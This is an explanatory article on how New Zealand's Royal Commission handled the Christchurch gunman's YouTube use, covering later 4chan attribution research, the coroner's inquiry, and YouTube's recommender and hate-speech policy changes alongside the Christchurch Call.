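# The New Zealand Royal Commission and YouTube's role in the radicalization of the Christchurch gunman

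## What did the Royal Commission say about YouTube?

The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the terrorist attack on Christchurch masjidain (Arabic for "two mosques") was New Zealand's official inquiry into the murder of 51 people on 15 March 2019. The Commission sat from 2019 to 2020, and most of its report concerns police, intelligence agencies and gun licensing. It also has some short passages on YouTube, because the gunman told the commissioners that he had drawn more from YouTube than from extreme right-wing websites. News outlets soon reported that YouTube had radicalized him, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, now has an entry on the case.

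Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold an extremist ideology. Many people who hold such an ideology never turn to violence. A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items each user sees, such as the videos on YouTube's home page and in its "Up next" list. Engagement optimization means training a recommender to maximize a measure of use, such as clicks or watch time. The worry about YouTube is that a recommender trained this way might lead viewers toward more and more extreme videos because those videos keep people watching.

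The Royal Commission discussed the gunman's viewing and his beliefs, but the government had told it not to investigate the company. Whether he watched extreme videos on YouTube is a separate question from whether they changed his beliefs, whether the recommender showed them to him or he looked for them, and whether he would have attacked anyone without them.

### The attack and the inquiry

The gunman, a 28-year-old Australian, had lived in New Zealand since August 2017. On 15 March 2019 he attacked worshippers at Friday prayers at Masjid an-Nur and then at the Linwood Islamic Centre, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. He killed 51 people and shot and injured another 40. *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* ("This is our home"), the Royal Commission of Inquiry's 2020 report, gives the legal history. The gunman pleaded guilty on 26 March 2020 to 51 charges of murder, 40 of attempted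 murder and one of engaging in a terrorist act. In August the High Court sentenced him to life imprisonment without parole, the first such sentence in New Zealand's history.

The government set up the Commission on 8 April 2019 with Sir William Young, a Supreme Court judge, as chair. Jacqui Caine, a former diplomat, joined as the other member in May. They took evidence in private, put detailed questions to 217 public agencies and received more than 1,100 submissions. Their report, which made 44 recommendations, became public on 8 December 2020, according to New Zealand Police.

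Those recommendations deal with the counter-terrorism effort, gun licensing, support for survivors and bereaved families, social cohesion, and implementation. None names a platform or mentions recommender systems. The two closest proposals concern hateful expression. One would create a new offence of inciting racial or religious disharmony. The other would widen the legal definition of "objectionable" publications, which New Zealand bans, to include racial hatred. Both concern what people may say or publish, not how software ranks it.

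### What the government ruled out

The Royal Commission could examine how the gunman used YouTube, but not what YouTube itself did. The government set these limits in the terms of reference, its written instructions on what the inquiry must and must not examine. It directed the commissioners to investigate the gunman's "use of social media and other online media". It also told them not to "inquire into, determine, or report" on a short list of subjects, according to the terms on the Commission's website. Part 1 of the Commission's report gives the relevant item as "activity by entities or organisations outside the Public sector agencies (such as media platforms)".

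The Commission could ask what the gunman watched, but the activity of media platforms was outside its scope. That ruled out examining how YouTube ranked videos for his account, what the company knew about its recommender, and whether a different design would have shown him different videos.

This restriction left the commissioners some room. Amendments to firearms legislation were also outside the inquiry's scope, yet the Commission discussed the regulation of semi-automatic firearms as context and called it lax. But it made no finding on the platforms. Its formal findings, which do not mention YouTube, concern what public agencies knew before the attack, how they divided their counter-terrorism resources, and how police ran the firearms licensing system.

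Many people told the commissioners that the terms of reference were too narrow, according to the Royal Commission of Inquiry's *What communities told us about out of scope matters*. A contributor to The Spinoff, a New Zealand online magazine, listed the exclusion of social media companies among the limits of the process.

The Commission's comments about YouTube are in Part 4 of its report, which narrates the gunman's life. When newspapers report that the inquiry "found" something about YouTube, they are referring to a remark in that narrative.

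### What the Commission wrote

The best-known passage is two sentences long, and Cole (2020), a historian of the Middle East who writes the blog *Informed Comment*, reproduced it in full when the report was released. In the first sentence, the commissioners report that the gunman "claimed" he seldom commented on extreme right-wing sites and had found YouTube "a far more significant source of information and inspiration". In the second, they accept that he visited far-right sections of the anonymous message boards 4chan and 8chan, but say the evidence they had seen was "indicative of more substantial use of YouTube", which is consistent with his account.

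The evidence concerned how the gunman used YouTube. It could support the idea that he spent more time there than on message boards, and the Commission accepted that much. But the passage offers only his own word that the videos inspired him. "Consistent with" is also a weak standard of support, because watching a great deal of YouTube is consistent with many explanations, including that he already held his views and went there for more of the same.

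The comparison with the message boards is also uneven because subscribing to channels, sharing links under a regular username and donating money leave a trail that investigators can follow, while posting anonymously on 4chan mostly doesn't. In its chapter on whether the gunman acted alone, the Royal Commission of Inquiry wrote that it had "no doubt" his internet activity was "considerably greater than we have been able to reconstruct". It thought he had probably posted on 4chan and 8chan, though it had no direct evidence. Wilson, Renner and colleagues (2024) later identified posts on 4chan as his. If the missing activity was disproportionately on the message boards, the surviving record would make YouTube look more important than it was.

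The record that did survive contains three kinds of trace.

The Commission had "no doubt" that the gunman "subscribed to right-wing channels on YouTube", according to VICE's *Christchurch Shooter Who Killed 51 Was Radicalized on YouTube and Facebook*. In the same sentence, it listed these subscriptions alongside his visits to right-wing forums and his extensive reading about immigration, far-right political theory and the history of conflict between Christianity and Islam.

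In 2017 the gunman joined the Facebook group of the Lads Society, an Australian far-right organization, and later its private successor group, where he first posted on 19 September. Cole quotes the Commission's description of him as an active contributor whose posts included memes, media articles and YouTube links. YouTube has since removed many of the linked videos for breaking its rules. He also urged other members to give money to Martin Sellner, an Austrian far-right activist.

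In January 2017 the gunman also donated to Freedomain Radio, Stefan Molyneux's organization, and to the National Policy Institute, a white supremacist think tank, according to Newshub's *Christchurch mosque attack* (2020). Molyneux is a Canadian who calls himself a philosopher. *Inside the Cult of Stefan Molyneux* (Jurg, 2023) describes him as a figure who built his reputation specifically on YouTube, where critics accuse him of spreading white supremacist ideas to millions. YouTube removed his channel in June 2020. The donation to Freedomain Radio is the best sign in the record that a particular YouTube personality mattered to the gunman, since people seldom send money to someone just because they watched his videos. It doesn't show how he first came across Molyneux, which any argument about YouTube's recommendations would need to establish.

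The dates matter as well. The Royal Commission of Inquiry was satisfied that he had a terrorist attack in mind by January 2017, and that he arrived in New Zealand that August with a "fully-developed terrorist ideology". The donation falls in that same January. The links he posted to the private group came after he had arrived. These traces show that he was immersed in far-right YouTube by the time he had made up his mind, and they are much less informative about the years in which he was making it up. (He also used YouTube for practical information, which has no bearing on how he came by his beliefs.)

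### "May have contributed"

The Commission discussed influence in the same chapter on whether the gunman acted alone. Many people in the Muslim communities suspected that others had helped him, or thought that he belonged to a network of like-minded people even if he was alone on the day. In response, the Commission described his online activity. He visited 4chan, 8chan and other sites and boards that promoted similar views and sometimes supported violence, and he also used YouTube, where he "spent much time accessing broadly similar material". The Commission said that exposure to "such content" "may have contributed to his actions", then went slightly further, saying that "it is plausible to conclude that it did".

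"Such content" includes material on the boards and other websites as well as YouTube, and the Commission never said how much influence each had. The closest it came to saying that YouTube helped cause the attack was therefore to say that extreme right-wing material online, some of it on YouTube, plausibly did.

Elsewhere the Royal Commission of Inquiry used stronger wording, but about the gunman's beliefs. Answering questions from the community, it wrote that his thinking was "likely" affected by far-right online communities and by other far-right material "he was able to source from the internet". It makes sense that the Commission used "likely" for his thinking and "plausible" for his actions. Radicalization and the turn to violence are separate steps, and it takes less evidence to believe that years of propaganda shaped a man's opinions than to believe that it made him kill. The verb "source"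 also suggests that he looked for the material himself, though an algorithm could also have recommended some of it.

In the chapter on acting alone, the commissioners also wrote that they had seen no evidence of "personalised encouragement or the like". In context, this means that, as far as they could tell, no person had individually encouraged the gunman or known his plans. It is not a finding that YouTube's recommender, which personalizes its output in a different sense, played no part. None of the passages on his YouTube use mentions recommendations.

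The Commission did name a specific influence on the gunman, the terrorist who attacked Oslo and Utøya in Norway in 2011. The gunman followed a similar course and kept a copy of that terrorist's manifesto, and the Commission thought that the gunman was, in this sense, "motivated by him".

### How far the commissioners believed him

Much of what the Commission said about YouTube therefore depends on the gunman's own account. The Commission interviewed him only after he pleaded guilty, when it had already reached provisional findings. The interview took place in private at Auckland Prison, according to Scoop's *Royal Commission Of Inquiry Into The Attack On Christchurch Mosques*, and confidentiality orders forbid him and his lawyers to discuss what he said. Outsiders cannot check the context of his comments about YouTube, such as whether he raised the subject himself or was asked about it.

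The gunman's answers were sometimes limited and sometimes non-existent. The Commission had "distinct reservations" about parts of what he said and "in some instances" did not believe him, though it found much of the rest credible. It assessed his statements individually. It rejected his claim that he was not racist, but accepted that he had acted alone and that his earlier talk of accomplices was untrue, because the money, the planning documents and the video footage all supported this. It had less evidence for his remark about YouTube. There was evidence that he used the site a lot, and the Commission had seen nothing that contradicted him.

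The gunman was the person best placed to know what had influenced him, but he also had a habit of misleading investigators. The Commission attributed several sections of his manifesto to trolling, the practice of saying things to provoke or mislead. He may have had a reason to play down the message boards in favor of a mainstream site, though the Commission did not suggest that he did, and he may well have been telling the truth.

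### The causes the Commission stressed

In its summary explanation, the Commission attributed the attack to an "unhappy conjunction" of the gunman's personality, financial circumstances, political views and way of life, and did not mention YouTube.

According to the Royal Commission of Inquiry, the gunman's parents separated when he was young, and his mother's next partner was violent toward her and the children. He had few friends and told the commissioners that he had had social anxiety since childhood. He expressed racist ideas at school, where a teacher responsible for countering racism twice dealt with him over anti-Semitism. He had unsupervised internet access in his bedroom, and he later told his mother that he had started using 4chan at 14. He said he began to think politically at about 12, and his main concern was immigration, especially by Muslims into Western countries.

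The gunman was born in October 1990, so he turned 12 in 2002, and YouTube did not open until 2005. A reader who believes what he said about YouTube should presumably also believe him that his preoccupation with immigration began at 12, in which case it cannot have begun on YouTube. The site could still have strengthened that preoccupation or supplied the theory he built on it, and the Commission's account is consistent with both.

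The gunman received about AU$457,000 from his father in gifts and an inheritance, largely from a damages settlement. His father had died in 2010 after an asbestos-related illness. The gunman stopped working in 2012 after an injury and never took another job. He travelled for years, usually alone, and then lived by himself in Dunedin. His father's money paid for his travel, his living expenses and the attack. The Commission thought his finances had significantly driven the timing of the attack.

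By then his political views had settled into ethno-nationalism and the Great Replacement theory, the belief that immigrants, especially Muslims, are displacing the peoples of Western countries and threatening the survival of Western society. The Commission thought isolation made these views worse. He had no workplace and no lasting friendships, so he had few people around him who might have softened his opinions. This "left considerable scope for influence" from the far-right material he came across in books and online.

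The fairest summary of the Commission's view is probably that online material influenced the gunman because so little else in his life countered it, and that YouTube was a large source of that material, perhaps the largest. The videos mattered in this account, but his family history, money and solitude had already made him susceptible to them. The Commission did not try to determine whether he would have become a terrorist without the videos.

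### From the report to the headlines

Accounts of the report began to omit its qualifications on the day it was published. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern apologized for the failings it identified and singled out the YouTube passage in her statement. The Daily Dot reported that she intended to raise the matter with YouTube, which replied that it had already made significant progress against hate speech. According to the New Statesman (2020), she noted that the gunman was "not a frequent commentator" on such sites and had found YouTube a "significant source of information and inspiration". This version omits the Commission's verb, "claimed", and its sentence on how far the evidence supported his claim.

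The press went further than the Commission. The Verge Today (2020) wrote that, according to a 792-page report, the gunman was "radicalized by YouTube". It also described the theory that a business model rewarding edgy content, combined with a personalized algorithm, is likely to radicalize people, and noted that not all researchers agree. The New Statesman wrote that the Commission had found he was radicalized on Facebook and YouTube. VICE's headline used nearly the same words, but in the article it was the gunman who said he found his inspiration on YouTube.

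The Commission's remarks give some support to the claim that the gunman was radicalized *on* YouTube, in the sense that it happened there, provided the message boards, Facebook groups and books are also taken into account. Saying he was radicalized *by* YouTube makes the company or its software the cause. The Commission did not claim this in its passages on his viewing, and the government had forbidden it to investigate the platform's part.

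Other readers of the report emphasized other influences. A writer for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, thought it showed that Facebook, particularly its Groups feature, had played an important role in incubating the gunman's ideas. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, led with his childhood in *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12* (2020), published three days after the report's release.

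## How well has the Commission's account held up?

The Commission suspected that the gunman had posted on 4chan and 8chan, but it had no posts as evidence. His claim that he seldom commented on extreme right-wing sites therefore went largely untested until February 2024, when four researchers at the University of Auckland announced that they had found his posts on 4chan. Wilson, Renner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out* that he had written there for at least four years before the attack and had hinted at his plans in 2018. If they are right, the Commission had not seen what he wrote on the message boards when it accepted that he used YouTube more.

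### How the researchers found him

The posts come from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, known as /pol/. Users there have no usernames, only an ID number that changes with each discussion thread. But the board shows the time, date and location of every post, and the gunman had travelled through many countries between 2014 and 2018, so the researchers could check whether a post came from a place where he was at the time.

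The team combined this with other clues. The gunman often gave away personal details, said he was Australian and repeated points he had made elsewhere. He also made distinctive grammatical errors, which appear in his online writing from 2011 and in his 2019 manifesto. The team searched for particular words, phrases and images, and read thousands of posts in hundreds of threads. Julia Kupper, a forensic linguist, helped them, according to The Conversation's *Christchurch attacks 5 years on* (2024).

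None of these clues proves much alone, since many Australians post on /pol/ and many people make the same grammatical mistakes. A post that has the errors, the personal details and the right country on the right date is much harder to put down to coincidence. The team kept only posts with several of the clues. It excluded some important statements that had just one or two, even though it thought they were almost certainly his.

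The first articles gave no total number of posts. By 2026 Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, two of the four researchers, had attributed more than 400 to the gunman, according to 1News' *Chch mosque attack inquiry asked the wrong question, researchers say*. Their book *He Told Us*, published that June, has a chapter on the method, according to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack*.

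The attribution of the posts to the gunman is probably mostly right, but it is an inference. The researchers' articles cite no account records or data from his devices that would confirm it. The reasoning also risks being circular, because people who search for posts that sound like the gunman may then treat what they find as new evidence of what he thought. The travel dates are the best protection against this, since they don't depend on what a post says.

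Even if several dozen of the 400 posts belonged to someone else, the gunman would still have been a regular on the board. A mistake would matter more for the claim that he announced his plans in 2018, which depends on two threads. But the poster in those threads said he was in Dunedin, the small city where the gunman lived, which is a strong clue that they were the same person.

### What he wrote, and when

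By 2015 he was praising the murder of nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, and calling for more such violence. During his travels he focused increasingly on Muslims. In March and August 2018, by then in New Zealand, he joined threads in which users raged about mosques in the South Island. When someone hinted at arson, he replied that it would come soon, and when others called for action, he said he had a plan. Wilson now says the gunman stated twice in these posts that he was going to attack mosques in the South Island, but the wording the team published in 2024 is vaguer.

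The Commission seems to have been wrong to conclude that he made only "limited lapses" in security while in New Zealand. He was posting about violence on a board anyone could read in the same weeks that he was preparing for it.

The posts also contradict his manifesto. According to Wilson and colleagues, he claimed in the manifesto that he turned to violence in 2017 after losing faith in politics, but he had been calling for attacks on civilians two years earlier. He also denied that antisemitism drove him, although hatred of Jews was central to the worldview in his posts. Wilson calls both the manifesto and what the gunman later told the Commission and other investigators "propaganda and lies", according to the University of Auckland.

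The researchers regard the posts as candid and the manifesto as propaganda. That comparison is fair, but the gunman also had reasons to exaggerate on /pol/. By the researchers' own account, he was seeking status there, among people who admired extreme talk. The dates of the posts are harder to doubt than the sincerity of any one of them.

The surviving signs of the gunman's interest in far-right YouTube begin in about January 2017. If he was already calling for massacres in 2015, these signs date from at least a year and a half later and show what he liked once he was an extremist. He may well have been watching similar videos in 2014, but nobody has published evidence of it.

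### What happens to his claim about YouTube

The posts bear most directly on the gunman's claim that he seldom commented on extreme right-wing sites, which was at best misleading. He posted more than 400 times in five years, or about three times every two weeks. That may be modest for /pol/, and "not a frequent commenter" could be literally true on a generous reading. But 400 is a minimum, because the team discarded many doubtful posts, and he kept returning to the same board for years.

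Some accounts of the research overstate the contradiction. The University of Auckland and 1News both say the gunman claimed he didn't use extreme right-wing websites at all. In the Commission's report, his claim was about how often he commented, and the Commission accepted that he frequented extreme right-wing boards.

The posts are only indirect evidence about his other claim, that YouTube mattered far more to him. They make his account of his own life online less credible, and they show that an influence other than YouTube was larger than the Commission knew. They don't show that he watched little YouTube, because he had no job and lived alone, so he had time for both.

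The researchers don't say that he watched little YouTube, either, and their two articles from 2024 don't estimate his viewing. In the first, they quote the Commission's passage on YouTube, say they "questioned this", and conclude that the 4chan community was "crucial" to his radicalization. In the book, Wilson and Dziwulski criticize the Commission for accepting his word that YouTube influenced him more, according to a review by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a news site with strong political commitments. Even if the Commission should have withheld judgment on the ranking, that would not prove the opposite ranking.

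The researchers base their case for 4chan's importance on its role in the gunman's life as well as the number of posts. In The Conversation, they argue that /pol/ was his community during years when he had only fleeting contact with other people. He imagined that he was talking to the same users over months and years, and assumed that many had become his friends. But because his ID changed with every thread, he could never build a reputation. Any respect he won in one discussion was lost in the next. Meanwhile, users celebrated mass killers in long, excited threads and claimed them as their own. The researchers argue that violence was the clearest way for someone who craved recognition to get it, and that winning this kind of respect is a crucial motive for some far-right terrorists.

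This theory is about motive, which is difficult to establish from posts. It does fit his last message before the attack, which was public long before 2024 and which he addressed affectionately to the users of 8chan. It would also explain better than YouTube does why he acted on his ideology, because an audience that cheers for murderers gives a person a reason to act. If the theory is right, YouTube could have been his main source of ideas, as he said, while the boards did more to turn him toward violence. 4chan sorts threads by their latest replies and has no recommender system that learns each user's tastes.

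The surviving evidence is biased here too, this time toward 4chan. Researchers can read hundreds of the gunman's posts because he wrote them on public boards, but no one has published a record of what he watched. The posts will therefore seem more important than the videos, whether or not they were. He could also have found some of the videos through links on the boards, in which case it makes more sense to ask how he moved between the sites than which one influenced him more.

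### Did the Commission trust him too much?

Damien Rogers, who teaches security studies at Massey University, writes in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* (2026) that the chair spoke to the gunman about his posting and "accepted his evidence at face value". He also complains that the commissioners did not disclose their methods or what information they had requested and received from agencies, refused to discuss the report after it came out, and permanently sealed their archive. Nobody outside the inquiry can now check how they reached their conclusions. Dziwulski adds that the inquiry lacked expertise in terrorism, extremism and digital media.

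The commissioners openly disbelieved some of what the gunman told them and compared his remark about YouTube with their other evidence, so it is too strong to say they took his account "at face value". They also warned that their record of his internet activity was incomplete, and correctly guessed that he had posted on 4chan.

That warning should have made the Commission more careful. With so much evidence missing, a comparison between YouTube and the boards was close to worthless, and calling the evidence "consistent with what he told us" gave the gunman's ranking of the two more support than it deserved. The Commission could have reported his claim as one it was unable to test.

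The commissioners have a better defense in their remit. The government had asked them mainly about public agencies, so the relative influence of two websites was a side issue. But the remit is also disputed. Dziwulski told 1News that the prime minister had promised an inquiry into what agencies "could or should have known", and that the final terms asked only what they "knew". The Commission's finding was somewhat broader than that. As the World Socialist Web Site quotes it, apart from the manifesto that the gunman emailed to parliament minutes before the attack, there was no information "provided or otherwise available" to agencies that "could or should have alerted them". Posts on a public board were arguably available, so the new evidence challenges this finding more than it would have challenged a narrower one.

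The Conversation article calls it "exceptionally difficult" to identify terrorists online, and Wilson accepts that one can't be too critical of agencies for missing the gunman before the attack. He objects to the failure to find the posts in the years afterward, when the gunman's identity was known. An unfunded university team found them after a NZ$17 million inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence had not.

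The sealed archive matters most for the question of YouTube's role, because it presumably contains the commissioners' evidence of "more substantial use." Wilson says the official reasons for sealing it include national security, privacy, and the Commission's view that it had analyzed the material well enough for the public to trust the result. Security and privacy are real concerns, but they justify controlling access rather than forbidding it forever. The Commission's view of its own analysis is a weaker reason now than it was in 2020. Wilson and Dziwulski would ideally like another inquiry. Rogers thinks a new one would probably do more harm than good after so long, but wants researchers to have at least controlled access to the evidence.

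### The coroner's inquiry

One official inquiry may still examine the question. In New Zealand a coroner establishes the facts of a death and can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, but cannot decide who is legally liable. The Chief Coroner opened inquiries into the 51 deaths in October 2021, and Brigitte Windley took over the following month. In *Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry*, Windley (2022) set out the issues she would examine, including the gunman's online life. She chose them after considering what the prosecution and the Royal Commission had left unresolved, according to Coronial Services' *The Christchurch Masjidain Attack Coronial Inquiry*.

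The issue has two parts. The first is whether what the gunman did online, above all between 2014 and 2017, "can be shown to have played a material role" in radicalizing him. Those are the right years to examine, and the Commission's evidence about YouTube was thinnest for them. The second is how far the relevant platforms monitored users for extremist content, then and now, which the coroner will consider examining only if the answer to the first is yes.

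Someone has to show a causal link before the coroner examines any platform's conduct. This sensibly limits the inquest, but it makes the role of recommendations hard to investigate. To show that YouTube's recommender influenced the gunman, an investigator would want the company's records of what it recommended to him and what he clicked, but the company's conduct comes up only at the second stage. The 4chan posts might establish a causal link on their own, but the relevant platform would then be 4chan. The published wording also refers to monitoring users but not to ranking videos, although a coroner who reached the second stage could presumably ask about both.

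The hard drive from the gunman's computer is missing, which makes the first part harder to answer. It might have held a browsing history covering both YouTube and the boards. The loss may matter less for YouTube than for sites he used anonymously, because YouTube can keep a signed-in user's viewing history on its own servers, and he must have had an account to subscribe to channels. It is not publicly known whether such a history survives for his account or whether investigators have it.

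Windley has held hearings on other issues. The first phase began in October 2023 and covered the day of the attack and the emergency response. A second phase opened in October 2024 with the gunman's firearms license but stalled over whether he should testify. He had supplied two written statements, and the lawyer assisting the coroner wanted to cross-examine him. Survivors and bereaved families objected that he would use the hearing as a platform, and doubted that he would say anything reliable or new. In October 2025 the High Court rejected their challenge. Justice Eaton held that the law gives coroners very broad discretion over evidence and that Windley had made no reviewable error, according to RNZ's *Christchurch mosque attack terrorist can be called as inquest witness* (2025).

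The families appealed, and three Court of Appeal judges heard the case on 11 March 2026 (Courts of New Zealand, *Court of Appeal daily list*, 2026). Nikki Pender, for the families, argued that Windley should have begun by asking whether the gunman's evidence was absolutely necessary. Kerry Cook, whom the court had appointed to argue the other side, replied that cross-examination was the best way to test the gunman's claims and that excluding him would leave a gap (O'Dwyer, *Mosque attack terrorist is 'like no other witness', lawyer says*).

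Both arguments apply to what the gunman said about YouTube. He made the claim in a private interview, where lawyers for the families could not challenge him. A good cross-examiner with the 4chan posts in hand could ask him difficult questions, but there would still be only his word for the answers. In a separate case in April 2026, the Court of Appeal refused to let him withdraw his guilty pleas and concluded that he had tried to mislead the judges, according to AAP's *NZ court rejects mosque gunman's appeal on pleas*. In Scoop's *Convicted 15 March Terrorist Will Continue To Exploit The NZ Legal System*, Abdur Razzaq, a Muslim community representative, responded that the community would ask the coroner to reconsider involving him. The hearing at stake is about his firearms license, so winning the right to question him there would not by itself get the YouTube claim tested.

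The judges reserved their decision on the families' appeal and appear not to have given it by early December 2026. The decision is not on the Courts of New Zealand's list *Court of Appeal Judgments of Public Interest*, but this is weak evidence because the list goes back only 90 days. As of January 2026, Coronial Services said it had not been decided whether to hold a hearing about the gunman's online activity. Windley appears to have made no findings on that activity since.

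## What did YouTube and the Christchurch Call do about recommendations?

Neither the Royal Commission nor the coroner has examined YouTube's recommender. Most of what YouTube and governments did about recommendations came before the Commission reported in December 2020. YouTube had started changing its recommender by the time of the attack, having announced the main change seven weeks earlier, on 25 January 2019. In May 2019, governments and technology companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist and violent extremist content online. YouTube tightened its hate speech rules that June and removed several well-known far-right channels a year later.

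None of this can have been a response to the Commission, and the January change was not a response to the attack either. Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next* that the change came a day after BuzzFeed described how YouTube's recommendations often steered viewers toward controversial or even prohibited videos.

### Recommending borderline videos less

In the January announcement, YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline content", and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about 9/11. The change would apply at first only in the United States, and YouTube expected it to affect less than 1% of videos. YouTube deleted no videos under this policy, so people could still find them by searching, and it could still recommend them to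 subscribers of the channels that made them.

Outside evaluators judge the quality of each video using public guidelines, and each video receives up to nine opinions. Certified experts, such as doctors, judge specialized claims. YouTube uses the evaluators' consensus to train a classifier, a model that predicts which videos they would consider borderline, including videos nobody has rated. Such models help review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and YouTube recommends flagged videos less often, according to its *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019.

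YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, from June 2019, reported that watch time of borderline videos from recommendations had dropped by more than 50% in the United States. By the autumn, after more than 30 changes to the system, YouTube put the average drop at 70%. It compared four weeks in September and October with January, and counted only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

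These are the most useful figures YouTube has given, because they measure what people watched as a result of recommendations. But the company decided what counted as borderline, did the measuring and published only the result. The unit is also uncertain, because Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), a version of the June post for Indian readers, describes the 50% fall as a drop in views, not watch time. Some of the later fall may have come from deletions, since YouTube banned some kinds of video between the two dates. And a national average for everything from flat-earth videos to racist ones can't show what happened to anti-Muslim videos.

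Because the policy made an exception for subscribers, and the gunman subscribed to right-wing channels, it would have had the least effect on someone in his position in 2018. It might have had more effect several years earlier if he first found those channels through recommendations, but nobody outside YouTube knows whether he did.

An earlier measure is arguably more relevant to the gunman's case. In 2017 YouTube began limiting recommendations of supremacist videos that it did not yet ban, along with features such as comments and sharing. Views of these videos fell by 80% on average, according to YouTube. That suggests much of their audience had depended on recommendations and sharing, though YouTube changed several things at once and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of each. The restrictions probably came too late to matter for the gunman, who had a terrorist attack in mind by January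 2017.

All of these figures describe the system in 2019 or earlier. In January 2019, YouTube said it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year alone, so its old posts are a poor guide to whether it still treats borderline videos the same way in 2026.

### New hate speech rules

On 5 June 2019 YouTube banned videos claiming that one group is superior to others in order to justify discrimination, segregation or exclusion, including videos that glorify Nazi ideology. YouTube also said it would remove videos denying that well-documented violent events, such as the Holocaust, happened. Channels that repeatedly came close to breaking the hate speech rules would lose their advertising income and the ability to collect payments from viewers through YouTube.

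Banning a video is a stronger measure than ranking it lower, because a ban also keeps it from subscribers and people who search for it. But YouTube did not remove Stefan Molyneux's channel until June 2020, when it also removed those of Richard Spencer and former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, according to Wired's *The Christchurch shooter and YouTube's radicalization trap* (2020). The gunman had donated to Molyneux's organization and to Spencer's, the National Policy Institute, more than three years earlier.

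Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who had studied far-right channels, told Wired that people with more mainstream audiences embraced Molyneux because he was not an overt neo-Nazi. This presumably also made him harder to ban. A rule against claims of group superiority applies more clearly to a video praising the Nazis than to one arguing that immigration will ruin Europe, and the gunman was mainly preoccupied with immigration.

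### YouTube's reply to the Commission

When the Commission's report came out, a YouTube spokesperson said the company had not yet reviewed the findings, according to The Hill. Cohen's *New Zealand shooting inquiry finds shooter was radicalized on YouTube* quotes a later, fuller statement, in which YouTube said that its 2019 hate speech policy had led it to terminate channels mentioned in the report and had increased removals of hate videos fivefold. YouTube also pointed to its changes on borderline content.

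YouTube told Wired that it had terminated 1.8 million channels in the previous quarter, 54,000 of them for hate speech, a record but only 3% of the total. It had also removed more than 9,000 channels and 200,000 videos for promoting violent extremism.

Daniel Kelley of the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, objected that counts of removals don't show how common such videos were before or are now. He is right, because removals go up when a company bans more kinds of video, even if its moderators work exactly as before, and when people upload more hateful videos. To judge whether the problem had shrunk, an outsider would need to know how often YouTube showed people these videos before and after the change, and how much its recommendations contributed. Wired noted that researchers outside the company didn't know how the algorithm had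 worked before, how it had changed or how YouTube defined borderline content.

Ardern said she would contact YouTube's leaders about the report. Neither she nor the company appears to have published an account of such a conversation, so it isn't clear whether it took place. In its public reply, YouTube listed only steps it had already taken.

### What the companies promised in Paris

Ardern already had regular dealings with YouTube through the Christchurch Call. She and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after the attack. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations*, those adopting it were 17 governments, the European Commission, Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. By 2026 its supporters included 56 governments and 19 online service providers, according to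 DevelopmentAid's *Special Projects* (2026). The commitments are voluntary and not legally binding.

In the Christchurch Call, the companies' main commitment on algorithms was to examine how their algorithms and other systems "may drive users towards" terrorist and violent extremist content or amplify it. They would do this "to better understand possible intervention points" and "to implement changes where this occurs". They might redirect users away from such content or promote "credible, positive alternatives or counter-narratives". They might also create ways of reporting on the work, designed with outsiders but "without compromising trade secrets" and without "unnecessary disclosure".

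A company could keep this promise by privately reviewing its own recommender, deciding that there was no problem and leaving the system as it was. The signatories set no deadline for the review and gave no outside body the power to check it. *The Christchurch Call is just a start*, published in The Conversation soon after the launch, similarly argued that companies had promised more openness about their rules and enforcement, but not about their algorithms or business models. This is slightly too harsh, because the Call does mention reporting on algorithms, though only as something that "may" happen and with an exemption for trade secrets.

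The phrase "terrorist and violent extremist content" also excludes many far-right videos that are hateful or misleading but don't promote violence. If such videos prepared the gunman for violent material elsewhere, a review that looked only for terrorist content on YouTube would miss them. A company could choose to examine the whole route from those videos to violent material, since it promised to look at whatever "may drive users towards" such material, but it wouldn't have to.

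### Livestreams and crisis response

The Call's early work concentrated on the spread of attack footage rather than recommendations. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021) recounts that Facebook dealt with 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video in 24 hours, and that YouTube at one point reported removing a copy every second. In response, the companies and governments made separate commitments on livestreaming and on sharing information after an attack.

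Much of this work went through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. After the attack they agreed to turn it into an independent organization. Its members share a database of digital fingerprints, which lets one company recognize an image or video that another has identified. In December 2019 YouTube hosted a two-day workshop in Wellington, which Ardern helped open, where 120 experts tested the Call's crisis plans. *YouTube's Ongoing Commitment to the Christchurch Call* (Young, 2019) describes the workshop but doesn't mention recommendations.

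The two problems overlap a little, since Bromell notes that algorithms may at first have recommended the attack video as trending content. But a fingerprint database can only catch copies of material that someone has already flagged, so it doesn't stop a person from getting used to extremist ideas over years of watching videos that break no rules.

### A proposal for experiments inside companies

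By 2021 the Call's participants had turned to algorithms and agreed to design a process for establishing which methods and information outsiders would need to understand what recommenders do. That November, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), working with the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts, proposed one in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*. They argued that outside studies, which would include the independent audits of YouTube, could not properly test whether a recommender changes its users' behavior, because that requires changing the recommender and observing the effects.

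Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a recommender and compare what those users do next. Because the assignment is random, a lasting difference between large groups is very probably due to the recommender rather than to differences between the people in them. Companies mostly use these tests to measure engagement, but Knott and colleagues wanted them to measure users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content as well.

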